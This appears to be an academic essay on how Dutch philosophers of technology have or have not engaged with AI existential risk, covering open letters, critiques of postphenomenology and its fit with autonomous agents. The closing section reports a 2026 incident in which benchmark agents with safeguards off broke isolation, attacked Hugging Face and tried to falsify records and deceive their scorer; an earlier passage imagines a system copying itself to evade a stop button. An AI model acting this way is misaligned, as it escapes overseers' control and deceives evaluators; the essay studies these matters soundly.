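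The argument from misuse requires neither premise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat accidents and misuse as a path to extinction separate from AI with goals of its own. They mention a 2022 demonstration in which an AI system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. If a terrorist used such a system, the harmful goal would be the terrorist's, so it would not matter whether the AI could reflect on it. Someone who fears extinction through misuse still has to explain how a weapon could kill everyone, which is much harder than killing many people.

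### An Eindhoven paper without mediation theory

In the article, Müller and Cannon cite nothing by Ihde, Verbeek or Van de Poel. They do cite Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, the starting point for meaningful human control at Delft, but they use it to support their expectation that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals.

The article fits the analytic side of the empirical turn, since Kroes and Meijers had asked philosophers to clarify concepts. It fits their demand for accurate descriptions of technology less well, because its main example is an imaginary Go program. It therefore counts as engagement with the argument by a Dutch department, but hardly as engagement by postphenomenologists.

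Müller had also worked on the subject before he came to Eindhoven. He was a research fellow at Oxford from 2011 to 2015, and he and Bostrom surveyed experts on when human-level AI would arrive. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2021), an overview he wrote at Eindhoven, includes the singularity among the field's main debates, alongside privacy and bias. Unlike Nordmann, he does not think that ethicists must choose between present and distant problems. In *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, Müller (2025) calls that a false dilemma, because any rational agent will consider both.

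Müller left Eindhoven in 2022 and now directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) in Erlangen, according to the centre's profile, *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller*. Dung was working at the centre when he wrote his reply.

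## What the record shows about engagement with advanced-AI risk

Müller and Cannon engaged with the argument for existential risk and rejected it. Coeckelbergh has explained why he would rather discuss the power of technology companies than dwell on extinction. The views of philosophers who have published nothing on the subject are harder to infer, because some may think the danger negligible while others may fear it but feel unqualified to write about it.

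A public letter is more informative because people have to decide whether to sign it. Since 2023, members of the Dutch school have had several chances to sign one.

### A signature from Delft

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. By the institute's count, 31,810 people signed.

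Jeroen van den Hoven was reportedly one of them. Computable, a Dutch-language publication for the IT sector, named him among the supporters, and *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy of the early list, has him at number 240. Both reports probably go back to the same list, so the second adds little to the first. The copy also contains mistakes, including several duplicate names and a signatory whose description is identical to that of a retired American senator. But Van den Hoven very probably signed, since his name had been in the press and the institute invites people to report signatures added in error. Neither report is as good as the institute's own verified list.

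His name matters because he was the first director of the school's joint ethics centre and, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, later directed the Delft Digital Ethics Centre.

His reasons for signing are less clear. Computable gives only the general reason that he and three other signatories wanted good rules first. The letter contained questions about whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also about propaganda and lost jobs, and a person could sign because of any of these. The Future of Life Institute's own explanations, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), come with a warning that they do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

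Van den Hoven could have supported a pause without believing in superintelligence. The letter described AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The tracing condition, which he and Santoni de Sio had proposed five years earlier, requires somebody to be in a position to understand what a system can do. If the letter's description was accurate, those systems were not under meaningful human control. This would have been a good reason for him to sign, but there is no evidence that it was his reason.

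Signing was at odds with Verbeek's advice to accompany a technology rather than pull the emergency brake. The institute cited human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as technologies on which society had already "hit pause". The conflict was only partial, because the institute was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw systems already on the market. A philosopher could help a school use GPT-4 well and still oppose training its successor.

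The letter also contained a rule that would strengthen Van de Poel's conditions for social experiments. Developers should be confident that a system's effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and the larger its potential effects, the more confident they should be. Under this rule, a government would find it harder to argue that medical benefits outweighed the danger of losing control. But the institute wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal courts' standard, and did not explain what evidence about a new kind of system could meet it.

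The early list cannot show who refused to sign, because it has only about 1,340 names, roughly 4 per cent of the final total. If five more philosophers from the school signed, and each had a 4 per cent chance of appearing on the list, the chance that none of them would appear is about 82 per cent (0.96⁵). That chance is probably lower for well-known professors who signed in the first few days, because many professors appear near the top of the list. Still, two Eindhoven signatories who explained their reasons in an interview are missing from it.

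### Two signatories at Eindhoven

Neither of the two is a philosopher of the Dutch school. *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in Eindhoven's university magazine Cursor, reported their reasons about a month after the letter appeared.

Wim Nuijten, scientific director of the university's AI institute, feared that an artificial general intelligence might endanger humanity's existence. He had once expected such a system in forty or fifty years, but now thought it might take fewer than twenty. European legislators were considering a compulsory stop button for AI systems, but he pointed out that a clever enough system might discover the button and store copies of itself elsewhere. He wanted more work on alignment, and he wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4's architecture secret, just as nobody would want nuclear weapons to be easy to make.

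Nuijten imagined a system that objected to war and to how people treat cows and pigs, and that concluded the earth would be better off without human beings. Such a system would be reflecting on morality, as Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence, but its reflection would not make people any safer.

Daniel Kapitan, a fellow of the same institute, called himself a technology optimist. He objected that outsiders could not examine GPT-4, and he wanted its architecture opened to peer review. He also wanted legislators to split up the large technology companies. He thought climate change was the bigger problem, because AI is in the end code and infrastructure that people can switch off. Yet he would support a categorical ban if necessary, after which society might introduce the systems step by step. Van de Poel also favours small steps, but he does not start from a ban.

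The two men signed the same letter even though they disagreed about whether a stop button would work and whether OpenAI should publish its design. So although Van den Hoven's signature shows that he was prepared to ask for a halt, it cannot establish that he feared extinction.

Other engineers and computer scientists signed too. The early list includes Robert Babuska and Robert Duin of Delft and Alexios Balatsoukas-Stimming of Eindhoven. Their signatures make it unlikely that the philosophers had never heard of the subject, though they don't show that the philosophers engaged with it. In the spring of 2023 the head of Eindhoven's AI institute discussed human extinction in the university's magazine.

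### The extinction statement and its successors

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, calls in a single sentence for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority to reduce, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This left signatories less room for private reasons, since concern about jobs alone would not have been grounds for signing.

Two Delft professors signed, Duin again and the roboticist Cosimo Della Santina. Van den Hoven, Verbeek, Van de Poel, Brey and Müller are not among the several hundred names the center displays first. It shows more names only when a reader asks for them, so this is weak evidence that the five did not sign.

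Some philosophers with related interests signed. Diane Michelfelder of Macalester College in Minnesota, who edited a handbook on the philosophy of engineering with Neelke Doorn of Delft, did so. So did Simon Friederich, a philosopher of science at Groningen, who is also on the early list of signatories to the pause letter. A background in the philosophy of technology, or a post at a Dutch university, is evidently compatible with taking the risk of extinction seriously.

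Häggström, who had replied to Müller and Cannon, signed both appeals. Peter Railton's signature on the extinction statement is more surprising, because he suspects that other kinds of learning depend on moral learning. He apparently did not think this suspicion was strong enough to make the danger a low priority. So someone can accept part of the Eindhoven argument and still support precautions.

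In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered 134,015 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". It is unclear whether any of the Dutch philosophers signed.

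The statement would test Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics, because a person can sign it without predicting that superintelligence will arrive. It is enough to think that companies are trying to build it and should not succeed before they can control it. A philosopher who distrusts forecasts could therefore consistently support the statement, but could also consistently decline to sign if they think that even a conditional prohibition makes the industry's ambitions seem more credible.

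A fourth appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, dates from the same autumn and asks governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. None of the initial signatories listed in its *Individual Signatories* gives Delft, Twente or Eindhoven as an affiliation. They include Sarah Spiekermann of Vienna, whose work on building values into IT systems is close to value-sensitive design. Don Norman, known for his books on the design of everyday objects, also signed.

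Royakkers, Mecacci and Zgonnikov signed the open letter about autonomous weapons, so a general dislike of open letters does not explain the missing Dutch names. But a name can be missing for ordinary reasons. Organisers often circulate letters among their own acquaintances first, and a philosopher may agree with a letter's purpose but object to one of its sentences.

### What the journal published

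An article can explain its author's position, while a signature shows only agreement. The *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* is a natural place to look for such articles because it has a collection on postphenomenology and AI.

In a small sample of ten contributions that the journal published around the time of Hongladarom and van der Vaeren's article on ChatGPT, five have AI or ChatGPT in their titles. The other five include a study of maps for humanitarian work and a comparison of guidance ethics with top-down principles for warehouse technology. By an informal count, none of the ten titles refers to alignment, loss of control, general AI or extinction.

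This count covers only titles, which may leave out much of what an article discusses. Luca Possati, for example, wrote about breakdowns and anomalies in AI, which could easily include systems that ignore their operators. Only a search of every full text could show how many contributors to the collection mention loss of control, and a passing mention would not amount to an argument about it.

The sample is also biased towards everyday use. An editor who asks for postphenomenological studies of AI will mostly receive studies of how people experience it, and an author with an argument about extinction would probably send it elsewhere, as Müller and Cannon did. Sven Nyholm, who co-wrote the warehouse article, had discussed the control problem elsewhere two years earlier. The titles are therefore better evidence of what this journal attracts than of what its contributors think about.

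### Disruption and catastrophe

The school's largest joint project is a ten-year research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies, which a group of Dutch universities began in 2020 with Brey as its leader. It covers technologies that upset institutions, social practices and the concepts people use to make sense of the world.

In the opening chapter of the programme's 2023 introductory book, van de Poel, Hopster and their co-authors pay particular attention to technologies that disrupt concepts, such as humanoid robots, which people may not know whether to classify as persons or machines. They recommend drawing on philosophical traditions from around the world, since a technology that upsets Western concepts may not upset those of other traditions.

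Later chapters discuss social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. Nobody has yet brought a human baby to term in an artificial womb, and no government has tried to cool the whole planet by reflecting sunlight into space. The programme's members were willing to write about technologies that did not yet exist, including one that could harm people everywhere if it went wrong, so a principled objection to speculative ethics cannot explain why advanced AI did not get its own chapter. But a book with room for four examples has to leave things out, and its authors would have planned it before ChatGPT made AI a subject of daily conversation.

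The idea of disruption may also have had some influence. When a technology disrupts a concept, people argue about the concept and perhaps revise it. This assumes that they survive and still have institutions in which to argue. Loss of control could count as a disruption, at least in its early stages, but extinction would leave nobody to revise the concept. A researcher could study conceptual disruption for years without a reason to ask how likely extinction is.

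Jeroen Hopster of Utrecht, a member of the programme, came closest to the other research community in a joint paper with Matthijs Maas, *The technology triad* (2023). When Maas signed the pause letter, his affiliations included Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They combined an ethical account of how technologies change values with a legal account of how they create gaps in regulation, and argued that values and laws also change each other. Their first example is European data-protection law, which influenced what people meant by privacy after digital markets had put privacy under pressure. Their second is generative AI, where they anticipate similar changes.

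The paper is about disruptive AI, not extinction. Regulators of advanced AI could use it as a warning that a law can change the standard by which people later judge that law. If a law defined safe AI as AI with a stop button, companies and courts might come to equate the button with safety and overlook Nuijten's worry about copies.

### Two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety have also developed apart outside the Netherlands. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

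The significance of the first figure depends on the relative size of the two fields. If researchers chose partners at random, half of all pairs would come from the same field if the fields were equally large, and 82 per cent would if one field had nine times as many researchers as the other. The concentration of the links is more informative, because it suggests that contact between the fields depends on rather few people.

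Philosophers at Delft and Twente publish mostly in journals and books, so a study of engineering conferences covers few of them. Counting co-authorships also misses people who read each other's work or argue in print, as Häggström did with Müller and Cannon. But the Dutch record contains similar collaborations. Müller carried out a survey with Bostrom before he came to Eindhoven, and Hopster wrote with Maas. Both collaborations depended on personal contacts with researchers outside the school. A lack of such contacts is a more ordinary explanation than a flaw in anyone's theory for why others in the school have not written about advanced-AI risk.

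### Verbeek

Verbeek's position would matter most for postphenomenology, but searches have found no statement by him on human extinction from AI. He may have discussed it in a lecture or radio interview that left no searchable text. He became rector of the University of Amsterdam in 2022, which must have left him less time for research, but he continued to publish. He and Olya Kudina wrote one of the journal's ten contributions, an article on technological systems and global events.

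Verbeek's theory is not a reliable guide to whether he would decline the question, since Van den Hoven's signature would have been hard to predict from his own work on responsible innovation. Umbrello said explicitly that he was setting superintelligence aside, so his readers can dispute that decision, but a critic who accuses Verbeek of dismissing extinction has no comparable passage to quote.

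## The objection that case studies miss technology as a whole

Several critics believe that the method of Verbeek's school makes it hard to ask questions on the scale of human extinction, though they had other large subjects in mind, such as mass production, digital networks and the damage people are doing to the planet. Some of these critics hold senior posts in the Dutch school. De Boer and Zwier (2024), in *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology*, list Vincent Blok as scientific director of the joint ethics centre and Jochem Zwier as its managing director.

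### What counts as empirical

Bosschaert and Blok found that the three groups who called for empirical study meant different things by it. Postphenomenologists call a study empirical if it works from a particular technology to a theory, but not the other way round. Feenberg moves back and forth between cases and a political theory he already holds. Like postphenomenologists, analytic philosophers work from cases to theories, but they take their cases from engineering.

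Two philosophers can therefore both favour empirical work and still talk past each other, as Verbeek and Pieter Lemmens, a philosopher in Nijmegen, did in 2015. Lemmens had argued that digital technologies undermine people's autonomy and their ability to act together. In *The Struggle for Technology*, Verbeek objected that Lemmens treated technology as one broad category with an essentially negative impact. Lemmens replied in *Love and Realism*, taking the charge to be that he applied ready-made theories "from outside". Bosschaert and Blok ask what would be wrong with that, since people know their own culture from within but learn more about it when they meet another one.

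Postphenomenologists do not always follow their own rule of studying particular technologies either. In 2015 Ciano Aydin and Verbeek applied mediation theory to the relation between technology and religion, and left particular technologies for future research. Bosschaert and Blok call the case studies that philosophers carry out themselves "impressionistic". Social scientists decide beforehand whom to interview and how to analyse the answers, which makes it harder for them to find only what they expected. Philosophers seldom do this, although they sometimes borrow case studies from researchers who did.

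Bosschaert and Blok's main charge is that the empirical turn has a "descriptive bias". They argue that its philosophers assume, without ever showing why, that close description of a single technology gives the best understanding of it. A postphenomenologist could study how Twitter changes what people mean by friendship, Feenberg could ask whether it helps democracy, and an analytic philosopher could examine the concepts its engineers used. All three might miss what Twitter has in common with search engines, automated share trading and self-driving cars. These all run on algorithms, which can influence people without anyone else intervening, often using data that users do not know they have given away.

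A researcher who compared several of these technologies would probably notice the pattern, so the example is a stronger objection to studying cases one at a time than to case studies in general.

Their second example is more damaging. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers claimed that mass-produced things have no meaning for people. Verbeek answered that people do become attached to such things, for instance because of the memories they associate with them. Yet he also praised products designed to be kept longer, and such designs would be unnecessary if people did not usually throw things away. Bosschaert and Blok conclude that Verbeek was right about some individual objects and Jaspers about the general pattern.

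One treasured lamp refutes the claim that no mass-produced object means anything to anyone. A survey could show how many people discard their lamps, and economics could help explain why manufacturers make lamps that soon need replacing. Neither requires a theory of the essence of technology. Critics tend to ask for both larger-scale research and a return to Heidegger's question, but philosophers could agree to the first without the second.

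### A question that comes before the case

In 2016 Zwier, Blok and Lemmens complained that postphenomenologists neglect Heidegger's question of how things come to appear to people as they do. De Boer and Zwier give the example of asking how a social media platform shapes its users' identities. An engineer might describe the platform's algorithms, and a psychologist might describe mental mechanisms. Both have already decided what kind of question it is. A phenomenologist would first ask how it came to look like a technical or psychological question.

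A postphenomenologist studying a chatbot in an office might ask how it changes the way employees write reports. Someone who followed Heidegger would ask how people came to see reports as output that should be produced faster, so that handing the writing to a machine seemed obvious. That is a good question, and a study of employees' habits could easily miss it. But a historian of office work could answer much of it, so those who think Heidegger is indispensable have to say what the historian would leave out.

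Zwier has himself suggested that postphenomenologists might reply that they already ask such questions "in a deliberately limited way". Dominic Smith quotes this suggestion in *Necessity, Entailment, Shared Agonism*, his side of an exchange with Zwier, and agrees that they ask what makes particular experiences possible. Verbeek, for example, asked what makes it possible for parents to experience a fetus as a patient. The remaining disagreement is about how much further back a philosopher should trace these conditions.

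### Bringing back the capital T

Lemmens also defends the phrase "Technology with a capital T", which proponents of the empirical turn made a term of criticism. He means that devices now form a worldwide system that limits what people can do with any one of them. He does not mean that technology is a fate nobody can influence.

Lemmens thinks postphenomenologists expect too much of multistability. Ihde liked to point out that people in New Guinea had worn sardine tins on their heads, which shows that one object can become something quite different in another culture. But nearly every smartphone runs one of two operating systems, and people all over the world have learned the same gestures and accept the same updates. A phone can have many uses and still make its owners' lives more alike. Finding out whether it does requires measurement, which neither Lemmens's examples nor Ihde's provide.

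Lemmens also noticed that postphenomenologists are inconsistent. They readily say that a single device inclines its users in some direction, as a word processor does by making sentences easy to rewrite, but they deny that technology as a whole has any direction. If a hundred million people use word processors, their small inclinations may well add up to a large change in how people write. That change would have a direction, though it would not need a will or a logic of its own.

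The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, on whom Lemmens relies, thought that people can anticipate the general tendency of technical change even when individual devices go against it for a while. This partly answers Ihde's warning about prediction, because the forecasters he mocked had mostly named particular inventions. Someone in 1990 who could not have described any successful phone app might still have predicted that computing would become much cheaper by extending a trend that engineers had measured for decades.

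Lemmens, Blok and Zwier have called for a "terrestrial turn" towards technology's place on the planet as a whole. Climate change is their best example, because no study of a driver and a car could have revealed it. But scientists discovered it through empirical work too, by measuring the air and modelling the climate on a very large scale.

Coeckelbergh's *Technology Games* looks for a middle way. It starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. Coeckelbergh proposes to study devices through the activities they are part of, and says this is "not at all opposed to an empirical turn". For instance, a letter of recommendation written by a chatbot makes sense only as part of hiring. If every applicant's letter becomes excellent, employers may stop reading them, which would change hiring for everyone.

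Yoni Van Den Eede offered a more sweeping reconciliation, arguing that there is no gap between the small picture and the big one because everything is related to everything else. *Maneuvering in the Interval*, a comment on his proposal, compares the search for common ground to looking for a high vantage point when lost in a forest. The comparison is too generous to the proposal, because a good vantage point shows which path to take, while a researcher who accepts that everything is connected still has to work out which connections to follow.

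### Cera on philosophers who solve problems

The Italian philosopher Agostino Cera is less conciliatory. In *Beyond the Empirical Turn*, Cera (2020) calls the turn "ontophobic", meaning afraid to ask what technology is. He accepts that younger philosophers had to free themselves from Heidegger's more mystical side, but thinks they abandoned the philosophical question too. He says they now suffer from "Mr Wolfe Syndrome", named after the *Pulp Fiction* character who introduces himself as a man who solves problems.

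Cera distinguishes problems, which disappear once solved, from questions, which can stay open after any number of answers, as "Why is there something rather than nothing?" does. He considers "What is technology?" a question, and accuses the engineering-minded philosophers of turning it into the problem "How does this technology work?" He also borrows Franco Volpi's worry that philosophy was surviving only "in the genitive case", as the philosophy *of* one thing after another, in a subordinate role. Cera argues that if philosophers only solve problems, the philosophy of technology will have abolished itself, because scientists, engineers and politicians can solve them better.

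He underrates what a philosopher in a subordinate role can do. The designers of the city's benefits model, for example, needed a philosophical distinction between two conceptions of privacy.

Cera has a stronger point about what such a philosopher gets asked, because when engineers have already defined a project, the philosopher has little occasion to question its purpose. Giving the philosopher time to do so may be enough to fix this. Albert Borgmann made a similar suggestion in conversation with Cera, saying that philosophy has Sundays, for celebrating insight, and weekdays, for working on problems. But a laboratory that has a deadline for deciding whether it could switch off its next system has limited use for a question that can stay open indefinitely.

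### Where power fits in

Some critics care more about money and institutions than about Heidegger. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) reports David Kaplan's 2009 warning that postphenomenologists risked remaining "naïve to power" unless they took up political economy and history. Feenberg wanted to replace the single human in Ihde's schemes with humans in the plural. The complaint is understandable, because the notation has a place for the dizzy patient, his chatbot and the world, but none for the company that owns the chatbot or for whoever might regulate it.

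Ihde and Verbeek wanted an alternative to *instrumentalism*, the view that technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people choose. *Beyond the means?* (2025), an article from Radboud University, concludes that they undermined this moral aim by giving up Heidegger's idea of an essence of technology, and that mediation theory is evidence of instrumentalism's "continuous appeal".

A designer following Verbeek's advice might learn how worn velour affects a couch's owner and use this to make people keep their couches. The influence then becomes one more means to an end. That does not show that the couch is neutral, because it may also affect its owner in ways nobody chose. The objection is stronger on the question of which ends are good, because listing a device's influences does not answer it. But Heidegger's theory does not answer it either, since it gives a designer no reason to prefer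 a durable couch to a cheap one.

Verbeek answered the charge about power in two articles, published in 2013 and 2020, that set out a political postphenomenology. Drawing again on Foucault, he treats power as part of mediation rather than as something that acts on it from outside. On this view, a default setting exercises power whenever it makes one choice easier than another. This account brings power back into the analysis but attributes it very widely. A user who rewrites a prompt and a company that retrains the model both shape the relation between them, and Verbeek would need a further distinction to explain why the company is so much more powerful.

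Longo and Kudina offer the most recent reply. They studied people who ask a chatbot to describe them, which seems as private as any use of AI. They drew on blog posts, news articles, an online discussion and some academic reflections. One blogger, Adam Chandler, asked ChatGPT to describe him based on all their conversations and got a text that "sounded like me without being about me". Other users posted their descriptions on Reddit, where one said that his could fit practically everybody on the site.

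In Longo and Kudina's account, users first enjoy being recognised, then notice that the portrait is not quite right and correct it. Some share the result, and over time everyone involved forms expectations of how such a portrait should sound. Longo and Kudina call this political in Hannah Arendt's sense. She held that politics concerns the world people have in common, which they come to know by showing themselves to one another and judging what they see. By this standard, the Reddit users acted politically when they compared their portraits, because they were working out together what counts as a good description of a person.

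Longo and Kudina also argue that people can take political action on an algorithm before anyone publishes how it works. Ride-hailing drivers have found ways to influence surge pricing without seeing the code. Longo and Kudina recommend that regulators examine how people actually use AI, alongside audits of models and data.

This is a good answer to the charge of individualism. Even someone alone with a chatbot reads sentences patterned on other people's writing and judges them by standards learned from others. But the evidence is biased, since Longo and Kudina could only find portraits that somebody had made public, and it cannot show how often people share them. To support the claim that language models tend to make everyone's self-image more alike, they cite a 2016 article, published six years before ChatGPT appeared. The Reddit users provided better evidence for this claim by laying their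 portraits side by side.

The study does less to answer Kaplan. Chandler could reject his portrait, but he had no say in how the company trained the model, what it charged or when it would withdraw the model. An account of how people appear to one another can omit these decisions, and the study largely does.

### Two laboratories

These critics were not writing about loss of control over AI, so it is an inference that their objection applies to it. Competition between laboratories is a good test of that inference, because people often cite it as a reason to expect developers to neglect safety.

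Suppose two laboratories are each about to release a new model. Six more months of testing would save a laboratory 1 billion euros by preventing accidents. But if only one tests, the other takes 4 billion euros' worth of its business. The table uses these invented figures to show what one laboratory gains or loses, in billions of euros.

| | The rival tests | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory tests** | +1 | −3 |
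| **The laboratory releases** | +4 | 0 |

The laboratory is better off releasing at once, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both release and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 billion if both had tested.

A philosopher who spent a year in one of these laboratories might write an excellent study of how its engineers see risk through charts and test scores. She would probably meet people who wanted to test for longer, and hear them talk about the rival. But she would be wrong to conclude that better charts would slow the release, and a second study at the other laboratory could lead to the same mistake. The cause is how each laboratory's choice affects the other, which she could find only by analysing the two together.

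She would not need the concept of Technology with a capital T, and it might mislead her, since a follower of Ellul could mistake the haste for a force that nobody can resist. A government would change the outcome if it fined each laboratory 5 billion euros for releasing without the tests. A laboratory that released alone would then lose 1 billion instead of gaining 4, and if both released, each would lose 5 billion. Each would therefore do better to test, whatever the other did.

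Her year in the laboratory would still be useful, because the table takes the managers' beliefs as given. The managers may think the rival is about to release when it is not. She could discover that error through a case study, and correcting it might do as much good as a fine.

### Fifty offices

Dependence can also build up from decisions that look harmless one at a time. Suppose each of a city's 50 offices hands its correspondence over to the same language model. Doing the work by hand would take 10 people per office. Each office keeps 4 people who still know how to do it, and plans to borrow 6 from the other offices if its system fails.

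A researcher who visits any one office will find the plan sound, because the other 49 have 196 trained people between them and can spare 6 as long as their own systems are running. She could visit all 50 offices and reach the same conclusion at each. But if the model fails everywhere at once, the city needs 500 trained people and has 200. The same shortage would stop the city from quickly withdrawing a model it could no longer trust, even if the model did not resist being switched off.

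Bosschaert and Blok's point about Twitter applies here, because the danger comes from something the cases share. Longo and Kudina's approach would reveal part of that danger. Once everybody is used to letters in the model's style, a handwritten letter may look unprofessional, and the staff will have fewer chances to practise. Ordinary case studies would also supply the most important figure, since somebody has to visit the offices to find out that the 4 people can still do the work. But somebody must then add up the figures and ask whether all the systems could fail together.

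The city could train more staff or buy from several suppliers. If one office paid for either measure alone, the other 49 would share the benefit, so no office has much reason to go first. The decision therefore falls to whoever is responsible for all of them.

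## Whether a theory of use can describe AI that acts on its own

When the city's 50 offices give their letters to a language model, someone in each office can still read the result, but an AI agent may work for days with nobody watching. Mediation theory does not obviously cover such a system, because every relation that Ihde and Verbeek list includes a human being. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* describes human–technology relations as the starting point of postphenomenological research. That research also tends to start from technology that works, which is a problem for studying what happens when an agent goes wrong.

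### Possati on broken tools

Luca Possati, who works in Twente's programme on disruptive technologies, traces this preference to Heidegger's example of the hammer. A carpenter who is hammering hardly notices the hammer, but if it breaks, it becomes an object to look at and repair. In *Mediation and Anti-Mediation* (2024), he argues that postphenomenologists took over this contrast and with it a bias towards use. For Ihde, a technology that fails stops being a means and gets in the way of the work, and a discarded one is junk. Verbeek called mediation a by-product of a thing's functionality, which suggests that a thing that no longer functions mediates nothing.

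Possati prefers Peter Galison's study of the space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003. A six-inch hole in the left wing led investigators to examine the whole space programme, including how NASA had come to accept dangerous technology. The accident changed how people saw the shuttle, so Possati concludes that a breakdown transforms mediation rather than ending it.

He distinguishes *technical errors*, faults inside a technology, from *anomalies*, irregularities in its relation with people that can occur even when nothing inside it is broken. He thinks both can protect people from what he calls *anti-mediation*, in which a technology that should connect a person with the world intrudes so far that it obliterates one or the other. One of his examples is a player who comes to prefer video games to real life. Drawing on the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, he compares this protection to a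 vaccine, which uses a little of the virus against the disease.

Possati opens with a woman he calls Emma, who told the mental-health chatbot Woebot that she felt so hopeless she didn't want to wake up any more. Woebot went on to suggest breathing exercises. Possati bases the conversation on Emma's own account. He accepts that the response can be seen as a harmful error, but he also sees an opportunity for her to stop believing that a machine could save her. By his own description, she came away lonelier as well as more sceptical. Another person in her state might have died. Learning from such failures isn't safe in the way a vaccine with a measured dose is, because nobody measures how badly a chatbot will fail.

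Possati's example from machine learning is less persuasive. He says that errors are essential to AI because training consists largely of reducing them. But an error in this sense is only the numerical difference between a model's output and the correct one, and engineers expect it from the start, so it has little in common with Emma's experience. Possati does not claim to have a complete theory, which he says would need a typology of errors.

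The distinction between errors and anomalies would still improve the study of AI failures. An engineer looking for a fault inside Woebot might find none, since it gave the kind of advice its designers had written for it. A researcher following Possati would also ask what Emma had expected, and one following Galison would ask who had offered her the chatbot and why. However, Emma noticed the failure as a user. An agent working alone can fail without any user experiencing it, and Possati does not discuss such a case.

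### Companions, puppets and delegates

A person receives the result even in Verbeek's composite intentionality, and also in Hongladarom's "double mediation", which Longo and Kudina describe as perceiving a world that a machine has already interpreted.

*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* extends the alterity relation by adding a companion relation, which it says has become plausible only because AI systems that use language appear to be persons. It criticises people who let such a companion write for them. The companion relation helps explain why someone confides in a chatbot, but not what an agent does when its user is away.

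*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) comes closer to describing AI that acts on its own. It argues that conversational and agentic systems propose how to divide the work, and that users accept, reject or renegotiate the proposal. This fits the case of a programmer whose coding agent presents a plan. But users can't renegotiate when a system acts without showing them a proposal.

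*Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) places AI agents between a puppet, which a person controls, and an actor, who performs with some independence. It argues that these agents remain bound to human direction, and it treats fully autonomous technology as speculative. That was a reasonable description of a program helping an author in January 2025, but it is less accurate for agents that can work for days and set tasks for one another.

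Verbeek also drew on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who described how people delegate tasks to things. A town can slow drivers down by posting a police officer or building a speed bump. Delegation suits AI agents better than companionship does, because a speed bump, like an agent, works unattended. But an agent, unlike a speed bump, can reinterpret its task or pass it on to other agents.

Marco Pavanini of the University of Turin thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (2024), he points out that Verbeek's cyborg relation seems to assume something exclusively human that technology then alters, although in the theory people and technologies constitute each other. He wants postphenomenologists to recognise that technology also influenced human evolution. This would make the human in the relation less independent of technology, but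 the relation would still include a human.

Pavanini connects the fear of nonhuman minds in the 2023 pause letter with wounded pride. He argues that people feel diminished when machines do things that people had thought only humans could do. This might explain some of the letter's appeal, but it cannot show whether the systems are dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident: an original analysis

Searches found no postphenomenological study of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The analysis here using mediation theory is therefore the author's own, based on facts reported by the investigators.

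OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. It describes what two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per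 cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in a service the agents shared for installing software. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues to how the benchmark's scorer worked. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" five days before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it.

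### What directed the agents

The scoring arrangements are a good example of technological intentionality, because they directed the agents' work in ways that nobody at OpenAI had intended. The agents soon worked out what text to submit. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the text in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to falsify the record or deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues discovered that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the text, so they could have submitted it and passed.

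They had taken the idea from the benchmark's published paper. This resembles what Ihde calls a hermeneutic relation, since they knew the scorer only through a text. That text did not match the version in use, so an engineer who inspected only the scoring program would have found nothing in it to explain their interest in falsifying records.

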